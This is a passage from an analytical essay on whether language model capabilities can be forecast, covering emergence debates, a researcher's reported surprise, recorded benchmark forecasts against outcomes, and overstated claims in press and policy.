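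Forecasts over longer ranges are less dependable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws as noisier for task scores than for loss, although simple power laws often hold under controlled conditions. A 2025 study by Lourie and others found that only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolate reliably.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite that finding and try to avoid the problem by giving the model an expert's worked solution and measuring the probability it assigns to each successive token. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still assign high probability to many of the correct steps, so it earns something like the partial credit that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. By testing very small models this way, Patel and colleagues ranked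 25 possible collections of training text for a 1-billion-parameter model, using about a ten-thousandth of the compute direct testing would have needed.

They also used the early stages of a training run to forecast its later accuracy, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. That range is slightly wider than the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, but forecasting a much larger model from a smaller one is harder than forecasting the rest of a run already under way.

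## What a researcher's surprise was used to argue

Dyer's remark seems to have been repeated very little outside the Quanta Magazine article. Two days after the article came out, the Lifeboat blog reposted its opening, but the excerpt stops just before the quotation. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the article on 17 March 2023 for its general point that models gain abilities at certain sizes and nobody fully understands why. Yampolskiy's *On monitorability of AI* (2024) cites the article in a passage on emergent behaviour but doesn't quote Dyer. The remark is useful mainly as an example of a kind of evidence often used in arguments about AI risk, an expert's report that a model did something unexpected.

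### From surprise to danger

The usual argument is that researchers tried hard to anticipate what language models would do and were surprised anyway, so nobody can reliably foresee what a new model will be able to do. A dangerous ability could therefore appear before anyone has prepared for it. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that if researchers can't predict what larger models will learn, those models could acquire dangerous capabilities "without warning".

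People were making this argument before Dyer spoke to Ornes. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues warned that predictable loss combined with unpredictable capabilities could lead to socially harmful behaviour. They added that the same combination gives developers both motives to release the models and obstacles to doing so. A year later, Ganguli gave Quanta Magazine an example. On BBQ, a test of social bias, larger models abruptly became more biased, but the bias fell when researchers told the model not to rely on stereotypes. Ganguli claimed only that researchers could not tell which harmful abilities would arrive suddenly, not that all of them would.

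Also in March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. It described "the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). A month later, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argued in more detail that new abilities are unpredictable. A model may consistently fail a task that another, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. Since scores on individual tasks can also stay level, get worse or go up and down, the paper concluded that nobody could confidently extrapolate a future system's performance. Two papers published after the Stanford critique, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025),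 still treat new abilities as practically unpredictable.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the argument furthest and concludes that monitoring advanced AI is impossible. He defines monitoring as accurately predicting, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might show. Nobody can try every possible text on a language model, so by that definition the conclusion is easy to accept. But it leaves open how often a good set of tests would miss something important. He also claims that emergent properties are undetectable in advance "by definition", although he allows in the paper's introduction that researchers may be able to predict some specific capabilities.

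Yampolskiy's reply to the Stanford group is stronger. He argues that even if small models already had the beginnings of an ability, that doesn't help with abilities nobody tests for. Partial credit can reveal gradual progress only on tests someone has thought of. CSET makes the same point.

*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* suggests that models trained to predict human writing can learn only skills that the writers had, and so should not develop abilities unknown to humans. This is only slightly reassuring, because people already know how to break into computers and make poisons. The argument also covers only what a model learns from predicting text, and developers now add other kinds of training, such as rewarding a model for correct solutions.

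### Four kinds of surprise

A model can surprise people in at least four ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| What was surprising | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text produced the ability at all | Bommasani knew of no earlier literature that discussed such abilities | Researchers don't fully understand what training teaches |
| The ability came sooner than forecast | Minerva's 50% on MATH | Forecasts were too low |
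| The ability rose abruptly with scale | GPT-3's three-digit addition | Small models' scores may give little warning |
| Users found the ability after release | ChatGPT imitating a computer terminal | Developers' tests were incomplete |

The choice of metric directly affects only how abruptly an ability seems to appear. Schaeffer and colleagues could make a curve smoother by changing how they scored arithmetic answers, but they could not change when a model first solved a problem or who discovered that it could. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that nobody disputes that large models can complete tasks that smaller ones can't.

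In the terminal example, an engineer at DeepMind prompted ChatGPT to act as a Linux machine and run a short program that lists the first ten prime numbers. ChatGPT finished faster than a real Linux machine running the same code. It may just have memorized the primes, since the list is common, but researchers still had no reason to expect a text predictor to imitate a computer convincingly.

Abilities found after release matter most for safety testing, and they can emerge without a sudden jump in performance. An ability could grow steadily through several generations of models and still surprise a developer who never checked for it. New techniques can also improve a finished model's performance, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Testing can be slow, too. CSET notes that almost a year passed after GPT-4's release before researchers had designed and run trials of whether it helped people plan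 biological attacks, which it didn't seem to do. A failed attempt to draw out an ability also doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

Dyer's sentence fits all four kinds, and he didn't say which he meant.

### What one person's surprise can support

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories from researchers whose programs imitate evolution, defines surprise as seeing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. Such surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience, so we can learn about the program from it only if we know what the experimenter expected.

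Dyer's remark came with no recorded forecast, so we don't know whether he expected the models to fail nearly everything or expected them to do well and found that they did even better. His later recollection wouldn't be a reliable substitute, because people tend to overestimate, after the fact, how predictable an event was. That bias would make Dyer more likely to understate his surprise than to exaggerate it, but we can't tell by how much.

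Surprises were also likely because BIG-bench's organisers had gone looking for them. Suppose they had predicted a range for the result of each of the 204 tasks, with 90% confidence in each range. Even if their confidence was exactly right, about 20 results would have fallen outside the ranges. A well-informed organiser should therefore expect some surprises, and these don't show that the other results were unpredictable.

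Dyer's remark is some evidence, given his years of work on scaling, but it can't show how large forecasting errors are or whether they are getting smaller.

### Forecasts that people wrote down

Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper observed in *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2023) that researchers rarely register predictions. The best early record comes from contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021 he asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to predict the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks by June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20% was very unlikely, but the best score was 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did, and wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the experts he talked to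 had also underestimated progress.

The model that scored 50% was Minerva, which Dyer had helped to build. Its score was one of the best-documented surprises in the field, and it came about nine months before Quanta Magazine quoted him as surprised. The timing also helped the argument that forecasters were too cautious, because Minerva's paper came out one day before the contest's deadline. The previous best published score was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a week later, the superforecasters' prediction of 13% would have looked too optimistic.

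Forecasts soon improved. In mid-2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for the following summer, assigning a probability to each possible score. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both fairly near the middle. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can foresee what models will do, at least on known tests a year ahead.

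Later results are mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. The survey's tests included FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems), SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix) and Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, reviewed his own and other people's predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

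| Test | Forecaster | Target date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Superforecasters | June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | Superforecasters | June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| FrontierMath | Survey median | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey median | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Survey median | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | End of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

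The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Todd, who joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, expected a lower score than that even a full year later, though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. So the same progress surprised some careful people and not others.

Todd gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months goes to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who expects each gain to equal the last one in percentage points will guess too low every time, and so can be surprised repeatedly by regular growth that contains no jump.

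The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

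Forecasters have not underestimated everything. An analysis that Open Philanthropy published in July 2023 found that participants in a forecasting tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and research publications. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI scientists predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their overall record "just right". According to Planned Obsolescence, those scientists had expected language abilities to arrive later than they did, and progress in games and robotics to come faster than it did. As Todd and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

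The forecasts most relevant to the argument about danger are those about dangerous abilities. The survey's respondents underestimated performance on Cybench by 20 points. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. That alone doesn't prove a mistake, since events with a 30% chance often happen. But Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found that many had not expected models to give meaningful help to non-experts.

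These results support concern about dangerous surprises much better than Dyer's remark does, because the expectations are on record and the abilities could do harm. They don't support the stronger claim that forecasting is impossible. Most of the benchmark errors were underestimates, and a forecaster who knows that can raise their predictions, though this is difficult in practice. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

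### Claims that went too far

Some of the press claimed that models were acquiring unexpected abilities on their own. A voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET points out that no scientific definition of emergence ever included this idea. Developers may not know which skills training will produce, but that doesn't mean the model decided to learn them.

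The Stanford critique led to exaggeration in the other direction. On 8 May 2023, Stanford HAI quoted Schaeffer as saying that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed", referring to the concern that making a model bigger might unleash something completely unpredictable and possibly malevolent. Schaeffer also said of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The journalist went further than either remark, telling readers that they needn't worry about stumbling onto such a system. Similarly, the explanation after Dyer's quotation was written by Ornes, not Dyer.

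By the end of the year the critique had reached Congress. On 14 December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its new AI safety institute. Three Democrats and three Republicans signed the letter, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office. They cited Wei and colleagues' paper as an example of work that had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", a phrase CSET quotes.

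"Debunked" is too strong a word, because Wei and colleagues had already warned about all-or-nothing scoring, and the large models could do sums that the small ones got wrong. CSET and Jason Wei both think all-or-nothing scores are often more useful. CSET also notes that the Stanford group devised its smoother metrics only after other researchers had found the jumps.

This last point is also the main problem with Schaeffer's reassurance. Predicting an ability requires choosing the right measurement in advance, which is much harder for a complicated task than for addition. The research organisation RAND tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Groups with and without a model spent hundreds of hours devising plans, which researchers then scored. CSET thinks some easily measured quantity might have predicted the scale at which a model would start to make those plans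 significantly better, but that developing such a measure would not be straightforward.
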